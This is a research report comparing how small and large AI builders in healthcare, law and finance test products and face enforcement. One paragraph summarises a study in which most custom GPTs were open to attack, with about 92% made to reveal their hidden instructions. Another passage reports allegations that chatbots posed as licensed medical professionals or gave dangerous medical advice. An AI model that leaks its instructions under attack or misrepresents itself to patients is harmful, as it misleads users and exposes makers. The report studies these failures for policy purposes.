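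Validation itself seems to be associated with fewer recalls, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

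Both large and small companies can skip clinical studies because the usual route to clearance doesn't require them. Stern (2024) explains in *The Regulation of Medical AI* that the maker has to show its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive, "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it." As a result, almost no maker of any size has checked whether its product makes patients better, by the count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

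Few of these devices resemble the products of application builders. Of the 903 that Ren and colleagues studied, 692 were for radiology, where companies generally train their own models to read scans. Stern adds that administrative tools rarely count as medical devices. A fault in the scheduling software that Dodo sells to clinics would therefore not appear in the recall data, even if it caused many patients to miss appointments.

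Stern describes a pilot programme, begun in 2017, in which the FDA planned to assess a manufacturer's software development practices and then review its individual products more quickly. Published assessments of companies of every size would have measured the gap in practice between small and large firms almost directly. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, partly because it had no power to demand information that existing law didn't already require.

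### Clinical evidence at health startups

In *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups*, Day, Shah and colleagues (2022) studied companies rather than devices. They scored 224 American startups that sold products for preventing, diagnosing or treating illness, giving one point for each FDA filing and each registered clinical trial. Ninety-eight startups (44%) scored zero, and 45 (20%) scored five or more. Of the 98 that scored zero, 32 made at least one numerical claim on their websites about improving patients' health.

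Day and colleagues didn't record headcount, but they compared the scores with each company's age and total funding. Their figures suggest that both were correlated with the score, although they concluded that neither was. Funding explained 8% of the variation in scores and age explained 18%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.28 and 0.42. With 224 companies, correlations this large would very rarely arise by chance, though a few very high scores make this calculation rough.

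Older startups probably did have more evidence, and better-funded ones slightly more. Part of the age difference is unavoidable, because the score adds up trials over a company's whole life. Funding is also a poor guide to an individual company, since 92% of the variation was unrelated to funding. This doesn't fit well with the idea that startups fail to test mainly because they lack money, but the study couldn't include the poorest companies. Every startup in it had raised at least $2 million in a single round, and the average total was about $37 million.

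The type of customer seems to have mattered too. Startups that sold to employers averaged 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for those selling to hospitals and doctors and 2.0 for those selling to insurers. Day and colleagues suggest that employers may set the highest standards or have the most companies competing for their business. Fewer than 12% of the startups sold to employers, so a few companies with many trials could have produced the difference.

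Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues (2023), in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness*, object that the score leaves out accreditation, checks by outside experts and peer-reviewed studies, and that many digital health services don't need FDA approval. All four work for Included Health, a digital health company, and one of their examples is the company's own randomised trial on antibiotic prescribing, which the score would not have counted. They have an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. A company that publishes one excellent study in a journal without registering it gets zero, while a company with five minor filings gets five.

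The score is also weak for comparing companies by size, because a large company with ten products will usually have more filings than a small company with one, even if it tests each product less. Points per product would be a better measure. Day and colleagues also acknowledge that a trial showing a product doesn't work earns the same point as one showing it does, which is reasonable for measuring a company's willingness to test but not for measuring the safety of what it sells.

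### Tests of legal products

Legal research suits blind testing because lawyers can write questions with known answers. In July 2025 the test company Vals AI put 200 such questions, collected from large American law firms, to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A law firm's lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gives 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation.

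| Product | Company founded | Accuracy | No response at all | Responded, but couldn't find the right documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexi | 2017 | 80% | 0 | 2 |
| Counsel Stack | 2023 | 81% | 4 | 0 |
| Midpage | 2022 | 78% | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 2015 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| Lawyers | – | 71% | – | – |

The four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. With 200 questions, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT scored lower for its sources, at 70% against an average of 76% for the specialist products, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site.

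OpenAI is much larger than the three specialists, so the result suggests that a smaller company can match a very large one on accuracy. But Vals AI gives the companies' founding years and not their headcounts, so any of the specialists may have had more than ten staff. The similar scores also fit the theory that builders who rent similar models get similar strengths from them.

The only complete failures to respond, seven in 400 attempts, came from the two youngest companies. That is too few to say much about company age or size. Failures to respond are also less dangerous than wrong answers, because a lawyer who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

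Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the largest sellers of legal research, didn't opt in to Vals AI's legal research test, according to LawSites, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis had also opted out of Vals AI's previous report, in February 2025. Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores come only from companies willing to show them. It also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

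Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that the big brands stay out of comparisons because they have more to lose, even if they fall short by a single point. Reputation would then have the opposite effect to the one in the economic argument. A well-known company may well test its product more carefully in private, but it has a stronger reason not to publish the results.

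In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested two of the large companies' tools without an invitation. They asked each tool 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of the laws it reported were wrong. Lexis made fewer false reports but found only 29% of the laws.

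A tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to build at the university, scored 83%. It had advantages, since the researchers set up its searches for these topics, while Westlaw's 300-character limit forced them to shorten the background they gave with each question. They also found that the official answers, compiled by government lawyers, had left out some real laws. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers didn't recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those tools' scores may be too low. Even so, the test gives reason not to assume that a large vendor's product is accurate.

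The products varied more at drafting contracts. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools, seven of them made for lawyers. It reported that the share of reliable drafts ranged from 44% to 73.3% across the tools, compared with 56.7% for human lawyers. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that general tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT were slightly more reliable than the specialist ones. With only 30 tasks, each score could be off by about 18 points either way, so the ranking means little.

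In tasks with a high legal risk, the specialist tools raised an explicit warning in 83% of drafts, compared with 55% for the general tools. A small company can add such warnings cheaply, and they help lawyers catch errors before clients are harmed. LegalBenchmarks.ai didn't report headcounts either. It named six of the seven specialists and described the seventh only as a "long-standing enterprise" platform, so again an established vendor's results are hard to identify.

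A vendor's own tests need more caution, because a company that writes the questions, marks the answers and decides whether to publish is unlikely to report a loss. GC AI, one of the named specialists, later published *In-House Legal Bench*, in which its product beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in every category of legal task. The models and tasks differed from those in the independent study, so both results could be right.

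*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that independent studies are still few and slow to appear, and that they measure different tasks. A buyer can't combine them to rank vendors, let alone to compare vendors by size.

### How much depends on the builder

Vals AI's newer legal research test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares models instead of finished products. It gives no direct evidence about companies, but it shows how much a builder's choices can matter. In the test, 13 models had the same search tools and answered 413 questions written by lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every requirement the lawyers had set and all its cited sources checked out.

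The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions but earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. The pass rate is lower because each question had about nine requirements, and a model had to meet all of them to pass. A model that meets each requirement 91% of the time, independently of the others, meets all nine only about 43% of the time. A builder could truthfully advertise either the pass rate or the partial-credit score. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best pass rate on this test rose from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October, so a test result can be out of date within months.

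The tools around the model made an even larger difference. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7% without access to search or case law. The application builder decides which databases the model can search and whether it checks its citations, so two companies using the same model can sell products of very different quality. Taking more steps didn't in itself improve results. Kimi K2.6 took the most steps but passed only 15.5% of the questions.

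Switching to a cheaper model, as Ben Broca did, can lower quality a lot. MiniMax-M3 passed 29.8% of the questions at $0.36 each, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.97 per question. A builder handling 100,000 such questions a year would save about $261,000 by switching, which is more than half of Parley's total listed funding. A large company would save the same amount per question, but a small one short of cash may need the money more. Model fees grow with use, though, so the smallest builders aren't at a disadvantage here as they are with fixed costs, and a company with few clients can afford the best model for each of them.

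### Finance

No published audit of AI tools for financial advisers or small lenders seems to report results by builder size. Financial products are also harder to test than legal research tools, because an outsider often can't tell whether advice was good until years later. Meeting assistants such as Winford's would be easier to test, because a tester could record mock client meetings and count how often each product gets a client's income or attitude to risk wrong.

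Mortgage lending has the best public data. American lenders report their loan decisions to regulators, who publish them with the lender's name, so researchers can compare large and small lenders. However, the smallest lenders are exempt, and the records don't show which company's software a lender used. Researchers could therefore use them to find a size gap among lenders, but not among the builders who supply their software.

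### Apps, chatbots and AI-written code

Researchers can test consumer apps in bulk because anyone can download them. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 free Android apps for children and recorded what data each one sent and to whom. They judged that more than half potentially broke American children's privacy law. The main cause was ready-made components for advertising and analytics, which developers use instead of writing their own.

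Many of these components had a setting that limited tracking of children, but most developers either left it off or applied it wrongly. Of the 1,280 apps that included Facebook's component, 92% didn't use its child-protection options correctly. About 19% of all the apps sent personal identifiers through components whose terms banned their use in children's apps. The developers had probably never read those terms, which fits the idea that learning the rules takes a small firm as much work as a large one. The study has no headcounts, so it can't show whether larger developers did better.

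The same problem appears with custom chatbots, which people make by adding instructions and files to ChatGPT. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Sunday Ogundoyin and colleagues, 2025) tested 14,904 of them against seven kinds of attack and found that more than 95% lacked adequate protection. Attackers could get about 92% to reveal their hidden instructions. Some of the weaknesses came from OpenAI's underlying models, and customisation made some weaknesses worse.

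Most of the makers were probably individuals or tiny teams, but nearly every maker failed, as in the American health privacy audits, so the results can't show a difference by firm size. Revealing instructions is also often harmless unless the maker has put something confidential in them.

Some apps now consist mostly of AI-written code. Lovable sells a tool that builds a web app from a written description, usually with a database from another company, Supabase. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable. In 170 of them (10%), outsiders could read data such as users' names, email addresses or financial details because the rules about who may read each row of the database were missing or faulty. Those rules are off by default when a programmer creates a Supabase table with ordinary database commands.

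A founder who can't read code may never learn that the rules exist, and an app without them looks and works the same to its owner. Lovable added a security scan that year, but Palmer found that it checked only whether the rules were present, not whether they worked. An experienced engineer would usually catch the error in minutes, so safety probably depends on whether anyone on the team has that experience. A two-person company with one such engineer could be safer than a 20-person company without any.

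## Enforcement cases and incidents in law, healthcare and finance

Product tests can measure an error rate, but they seldom explain how an error got past the company. Regulators and journalists who investigate a single failure can often find out who knew about it, who should have checked and how it came to light. Such cases can show how a particular harm happens, but not how often it happens that way at small companies, because they come from complaints, regulators' sweeps and news stories rather than a random sample.

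### Medvi

Medvi, a telehealth company in Los Angeles, sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, according to the New York Times profile quoted in Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*. In 2025, its first full year, it had $401 million in sales. Gallagher and his brother are its only employees, but it also pays contractors and outside agencies. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait*, in a trade newsletter, reports a 2025 profit of $65 million and 250,000 customers.

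Medvi sells drugs rather than clinical software, so it isn't an application builder. It used AI to write its code, make its advertisements and answer its customers. Two other firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Medvi handled marketing and customer service itself, and most of the reported failures happened there.

On February 20, 2026, the FDA sent Medvi a warning letter about claims on the website medvi.io. Medvi sells compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes and the FDA doesn't review before sale. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the FDA objected to wording that implied Medvi made the drugs and the agency had evaluated them. On April 3, Buntz also found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many of them under the names of doctors who don't seem to exist, such as "Professor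 Albust Dongledore".

Gallagher replied that an affiliate, an outside marketer who earns a fee for sending customers, ran medvi.io, and that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He also said his company had never received a letter from the FDA, but the FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC" and used the company's email address. Harrison Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.io listed Medvi's email address as its contact in May 2025, and that Medvi's main site showed the same kind of Medvi-labelled bottles in December 2025, when the FDA examined medvi.io.

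Even if Gallagher is right about the affiliate, his account means that Medvi didn't know what other people were publishing in its name. Checking 5,000 advertisements at five minutes each would take one person about 10 working weeks. Medvi could easily have paid for that, so limited assets are a poor explanation for not checking them. The company had also been warned. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* reports that in September 2025 the National Consumers League and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies.

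Two less famous failures at Medvi are closer to the problems of an AI builder. According to Telecare Aware, Medvi's chatbots at first invented prices and products. The company also sent customers links to their intake forms, and anyone who changed a digit in the link could open somebody else's record. The person who found the flaw got it fixed through an assistant at Medvi, but the company apparently never reported it to federal health officials. This evidence is weak because Telecare Aware was summarising other outlets' reports. The flaw is common, though, and like the missing database rules in Lovable apps, it goes unnoticed unless the owner looks for it.

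Outsourcing compliance to a specialist is a sensible way for a firm like Medvi to handle fixed costs, but a weakness at the supplier can affect all its customers at once, however careful they are. In January 2026 an intruder broke into the systems of OpenLoop, Medvi's supplier, and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenLoop describe Medvi as one of dozens of storefronts in its network.

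Regulators have accused large companies of similar violations. Hims & Hers, a listed telehealth company with more than a thousand employees, received two FDA warning letters in September 2025 over its claims about compounded drugs, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In July 2026 the FTC sued the company for allegedly sharing patients' health data with advertisers and misleading customers. The company called the claims "baseless", according to Hughes (2026) in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*. Five states joined the suit in November, the FTC (2026) announced.

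The cases over medical advice from AI systems involve larger platforms, not these two companies. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that some of its chatbots had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The law firm Cooley (2026) puts Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people a month. In July a former pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him specific diagnoses and discouraged him from seeking emergency care shortly before he went into intensive care with a blood clot in the lungs, according to Medical Economics' *Pastor sues OpenAI over ChatGPT medical advice* (2026). Courts haven't established either set of allegations.

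### DoNotPay

DoNotPay is a better match for the small application builder, although it sold to consumers rather than to law firms. It advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", and some of its features ran on OpenAI's models. The FTC accused it in September 2024 of making claims it couldn't support, and finalised a settlement in early 2025. DoNotPay paid $193,000 without admitting liability. It also had to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service, and to stop claiming that it performed like a human lawyer unless it had evidence.

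The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched the work of a human lawyer, and that it hadn't hired or retained any lawyers. The lack of lawyers would largely explain the lack of testing, since it takes a lawyer to judge whether a legal document is any good. A shortage of money probably wasn't the cause, because investors had valued the company at $210 million in 2021. A founder without legal training could run such a service for years without noticing problems, particularly if customers who received bad documents blamed the court or the other side.

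The payment was also small compared with the cost of being careful. In the earlier example, proper testing cost $50,000 a year, so a company that skipped it would save money on average unless its chance of having to pay $193,000 was more than about 26% a year. This leaves out legal fees, lost customers and bad press, which may well have cost DoNotPay more than the settlement did.

Large organisations make the same kind of mistake with more people involved. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, a personal injury firm with more than 1,000 lawyers, used the firm's in-house AI tool to add case law to a filing in a lawsuit against Walmart, and eight of the nine cases cited didn't exist. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined that lawyer $3,000 and two others, one from Morgan & Morgan and one from a separate local firm, $1,000 each for signing the document without checking it. The two who signed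 resemble the product managers in Smith and colleagues' interviews who assumed that a colleague had already checked.

### Investment advisers

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, settled with two small firms over false claims about AI. Delphia, based in Toronto, had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, but it had no such system and paid $225,000. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and paid $175,000. Neither admitted the SEC's findings.

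The Delphia case is unusual because an inspection uncovered the problem. SEC examiners questioned the firm in 2021, and it conceded that it hadn't used client data in that way. It corrected some of its statements but went on making similar claims until 2023, so it knew about the problem for two years without fully correcting it. In the California factories, injuries fell after a single inspection, but it was impossible to tell whether knowledge or pressure caused the drop. Delphia is one firm, but its behaviour suggests that pressure matters. It also wasn't short of money, since it had raised $60 million in 2022.

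These two firms exaggerated what their technology did, so their clients got an ordinary service under a false description. The SEC's case against Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with well over 1,000 employees, involved faults in working models. The SEC found that staff knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the models that picked the firm's trades, but that the firm didn't fix this until August 2023. During that time one employee made unauthorised changes that left some funds about $165 million worse off and others more than $400 million better off. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, having already repaid the funds that lost money. In a two-person firm, the other person would notice such a change fairly soon, but the firm wouldn't have the money to repay anybody.

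### Why the cases involve so much advertising

The cases against Medvi, DoNotPay and the two advisers all rest mainly on what the companies told the public. Regulators can read many companies' websites without the companies' help. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the FDA sent Medvi's letter and 29 others on the same day, after examining company websites in December 2025. The FDA said that over six months it had sent thousands of letters about misleading advertising, more than in the previous ten years combined. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to another 25 telehealth companies in June.

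A sweep of this kind would not find an AI assistant that forgets to ask about chest pain. The patient in the OpenAI case could sue partly because the conversation was on his own screen, whereas a patient whose doctor reads an AI summary has no comparable record to show a court. Enforcement records therefore probably overrepresent false claims by small companies and underrepresent bad output. The records also don't include how many companies of each size the regulators looked at, so nobody can calculate a rate for each size from the letters.

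### Court filings with invented cases

Courts have produced a larger set of incidents, for which we can estimate a rough rate. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. In each, a lawyer's filing contained errors that the court or the other side attributed to AI, typically citations of nonexistent cases. The court orders date from June 2023 to October 2025. Pfefferkorn looked up the size of every firm involved and found that 90% were solo practices or had 25 or fewer lawyers.

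These lawyers used AI and didn't build it, so the figure can't measure the size gap between builders. It is still a useful example of how to read incident counts, because the 90% has to be compared with the share of American lawyers who work in small firms.

The 90% is a share of firms, not cases. Some cases involved more than one firm, which brings the total to 129 entries: 65 solo practitioners, 51 firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, 11 larger firms and two government offices. Without the government offices, solo practitioners and small firms make up 116 of 127, or 91%.

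There seems to be no count of litigators by firm size. The nearest substitute is the American Bar Foundation's count of all lawyers in private practice, whose detailed figures are for 2005. About 49% worked alone and another 26% worked in firms of 2 to 20 lawyers. Using a cutoff of 20 lawyers instead of 25 makes little difference.

| Size of practice | Share of AI incidents | Share of private-practice lawyers | Incidents relative to lawyers |
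| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solo | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 40% | 26% | 1.5 |
| More than 25 lawyers | 9% | 25% | 0.3 |

Small firms therefore account for 91% of the incidents and about 75% of the lawyers, an excess of 16 percentage points. If c is their share of incidents and b their share of lawyers, the incident rate per lawyer in small firms, divided by the rate in larger ones, is

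[c / (1 − c)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)] = (0.91 / 0.09) ÷ (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 3.5,

using unrounded shares. With only 11 larger firms in the data, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6. The excess is also concentrated in firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Solo practitioners, who have nobody to check their work, appear about as often as their numbers would predict.

Cases per lawyer may be the wrong measure, since an invented citation can only appear in a filing. Many lawyers at large firms work on deals and never go to court, and those who do often write briefs as a team. If small-firm lawyers each file 3.5 times as many briefs as large-firm lawyers, that accounts for the whole difference. This is quite plausible, though many solo practitioners also spend their time out of court, on wills and house sales. However, the lawyer figures date from 2005 and large firms have grown since, so small firms' share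 of lawyers is probably lower now and their excess of cases a little larger.

Counting firms instead of lawyers reverses the comparison. In 2005, firms with more than 20 lawyers made up less than 1% of all practices, including solo practitioners, yet larger firms account for 9% of the incidents. A large firm is therefore many times more likely than a small one to appear in the database, mainly because it has more people who can make a mistake.

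The chance that errors are detected probably differs by firm size too. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Small plaintiffs' firms often sue companies that can afford large defence firms, which have staff to check every citation. Errors by small law firms may therefore be more likely to be detected than errors by large ones, whereas among AI builders the reverse is probably true.

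Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five, so most of the named products come from very large companies. This is not evidence that large builders are more careless than small ones, because it has the same flaw as the 90% figure. Far more lawyers use ChatGPT than a product from a three-person startup, and the court records don't show how many briefs lawyers wrote with each tool without trouble.

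## Size thresholds and lighter rules for small firms

The law against misleading customers applies equally to DoNotPay and Hims & Hers. Many other rules are lighter for small firms, and lawmakers can lighten them in three ways. A size exemption removes a duty for firms below a set headcount or turnover. A simplified route keeps the duty but lets small firms meet it with a shorter form or a cheaper procedure. A risk-based rule ignores size and attaches duties to products that could do serious harm, so a two-person maker of diagnostic software has duties that a large maker of spell-checkers doesn't.

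In the earlier example, testing cost a fixed $50,000 a year and prevented 80 cents of harm per client, so it was worthwhile for a builder with more than 62,500 clients. Suppose a law requires the testing only from firms with at least ten staff. A six-person builder with 400,000 clients is exempt, and if it skips testing, it saves $50,000 but leaves its clients exposed to $320,000 of preventable harm. A 60-person builder with 20,000 clients must spend $50,000 to prevent $16,000 of harm. Both results are wasteful because the exemption is based on staff numbers, while the benefit of testing depends on the number of clients.

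If a ready-made procedure cut the cost of testing to $10,000, the break-even point would fall to 12,500 clients, and the duty would make sense for many more small builders. Higher risk would also lower the break-even point. If each client stood to lose ten times as much, as with a mistaken diagnosis compared with a mistaken appointment, even the $50,000 testing would be worthwhile from 6,250 clients.

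### Small public companies without an auditor's check

The best evidence on size exemptions comes from American financial reporting rules. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of public companies to assess their own financial controls, the procedures that catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. Section 404(b) of the Act also requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The SEC repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by the public, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

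In 2011, SEC staff advised against extending the exemption because it already covered about 60% of companies, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. So every public company assesses itself, but only some need an outside auditor to confirm the result. Lawmakers could choose the same arrangement for AI builders.

The exemption saves companies money. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. The sample had only 98 companies, and some of the increase came from their growth. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies without the exemption paid 19% more. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to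 small firms?*, found that the audit cost small companies proportionately more, but noted that this doesn't prove the costs exceed the benefits.

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They based this on the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 (Freewritings.law, 2018). But some exempt companies failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective and left the problems unfixed, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Their share prices also took longer to fall, and Ge and colleagues put the delayed decline at $935 million of market value.

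The $935 million is hard to add to the other cost because, when bad news comes late, investors who buy in the meantime lose roughly what the sellers gain. Without the $935 million, the exemption still cost nearly twice what it saved, though any estimate of how those companies would have performed with an auditor is uncertain. All exempt companies shared the savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported.

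Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, give a less clear picture. In SEC figures reproduced by GAO, 2.5% of small exempt companies a year made a material restatement between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the auditor's check and 1.5% of the largest. Exempt companies that had recently listed had the highest rate, 4.0%. Those companies are generally young and can be fairly large, so age may matter more than size here.

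More recent figures look worse for exempt companies, which made 62% of restatements in 2023. If they still made up about 49% of companies, the share SEC officials gave GAO in connection with the 2021 figures, an exempt company was about 1.7 times as likely to restate as a non-exempt one. Without an auditor's check, some errors at exempt companies probably go undetected, so the true difference may be larger.

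Auditors also miss many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Only 34% of them had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before.

### Employers that inspectors skip

OSHA exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections only, and still investigates deaths there. The randomised studies left out the smallest firms, so they can't show how many injuries the exemption causes.

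An agency that can make only a limited number of inspections has a reason to exempt small firms, because a visit to a larger firm can prevent more injuries. If the 9.4% drop in injuries after California's inspections held at a firm with ten staff and one injury every two years, one visit would prevent about a quarter of an injury over five years. At a firm with 100 staff and the same injury rate per worker, it would prevent more than two.

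The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for software, because a visit to a six-person company that handles intake for hundreds of clinics could protect more people than a visit to a 300-person company with a few dozen customers. A regulator of AI products that copied OSHA's size cutoff would skip some of the most useful visits.

### French firms with 49 employees

Thresholds can also change how firms behave, or at least what they report. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council, a profit-sharing plan and, during the years researchers studied, a health and safety committee. Tax records show a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a drop at 50.

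*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of the rules. It found that they had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and small firms gained. On this account, firms stay small to avoid the rules, and the economy loses the output they would have produced by growing.

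Askenazy, Breda and colleagues dispute this in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022). Tax records contain the headcount that employers declare, and when the researchers counted employees from payroll records instead, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer staff than they had rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Careless reporting wouldn't produce this pattern, because firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one and firms with 51 to leave out two, which put both at 49.

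The law instead counts staff in full-time equivalents, but that number is hard to calculate and nobody publishes it. Trade unions and employees can usually look up only the declared figure, and firms face no tax penalty for declaring a false one. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49. Many French firms therefore seem to have avoided the duties without staying small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) conclude in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth.

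If they are right, the economic loss is smaller than Garicano and colleagues estimated, but the loss of protection is larger. Some workers in firms with 55 employees had no health and safety committee because their employer had declared 49.

AI builders could avoid a headcount limit even more easily, without lying. The number in the French tax records leaves out temporary workers, and a company like Medvi, which relies on contractors and outside agencies, would declare only two employees. Companies may also be able to plan around limits based on money. According to the accounting firm Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies*, Ann Wagner, who chairs a House subcommittee on capital markets, says some companies arrange their growth and fundraising to stay exempt from the auditor's check.

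### What the EU's AI Act gives small builders

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores people for loans or sets the price of their health insurance, systems that help judges research the law, and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Software that drafts letters for an immigration lawyer or takes notes for a financial adviser would mostly fall outside this category. The high-risk duties, and the relief small firms get from them, are therefore irrelevant to many small builders in law and finance.

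The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, changed the Act on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the industry association ACT, says the association's members had complained that those duties were out of proportion for small companies. The change that helps small companies most is a delay that applies to companies of every size. High-risk uses such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

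The relief that does depend on size now reaches firms with up to 749 staff:

| | Under 250 staff | 250 to 749 staff | Larger firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documents | Short form | Short form | Full documents |
| Quality management | Scaled to size, with a simplified route for some parts | Scaled to size | Scaled to size, so in practice close to full |
| Top fine for breaching high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower | Whichever is lower | Whichever is higher |
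| Start of high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Same | Same |

Most of these rules simplify compliance but do not exempt small firms from it. The short form of the documents covers the same subjects as the full version, and the bodies that approve high-risk products have to accept it. A small firm can organise its quality management more simply, but its product has to provide the same level of protection. Before 2026, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use the simplified route for quality management. It is now open to firms with up to 249 staff, unless they have partner or linked companies. A builder that is 30% owned by a large software company would normally not qualify.

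The cap on fines is harder to defend. A builder with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000 for breaking the high-risk duties. This is less than a year of testing costs in the earlier example, so the fine alone wouldn't make testing worthwhile even if the regulator caught the builder every year. A fine that shrinks with turnover adds to the problem of limited assets. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which is a much more serious threat to a company with only one product.

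Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A small lender's scoring tool launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged may never have to comply. Changing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, so a builder could have a reason to keep an old model after a safer one comes out.

The rule on supplier agreements may help small builders more than the short forms do. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk product must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the builder, and since the 2026 changes regulators can fine a supplier that doesn't. A two-person company has little power to get such an agreement from a model provider by itself.

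Lawmakers raised the limit from 250 to 750 staff to avoid what the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026) calls "cliff-edge situations", in which a growing firm suddenly faces much heavier duties. The jump now comes at a size that fewer firms reach. To count as a small mid-cap, a firm must also have either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. A company with Medvi's two employees and $401 million in sales could therefore qualify if its assets were small enough.

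### Colorado's rules by use

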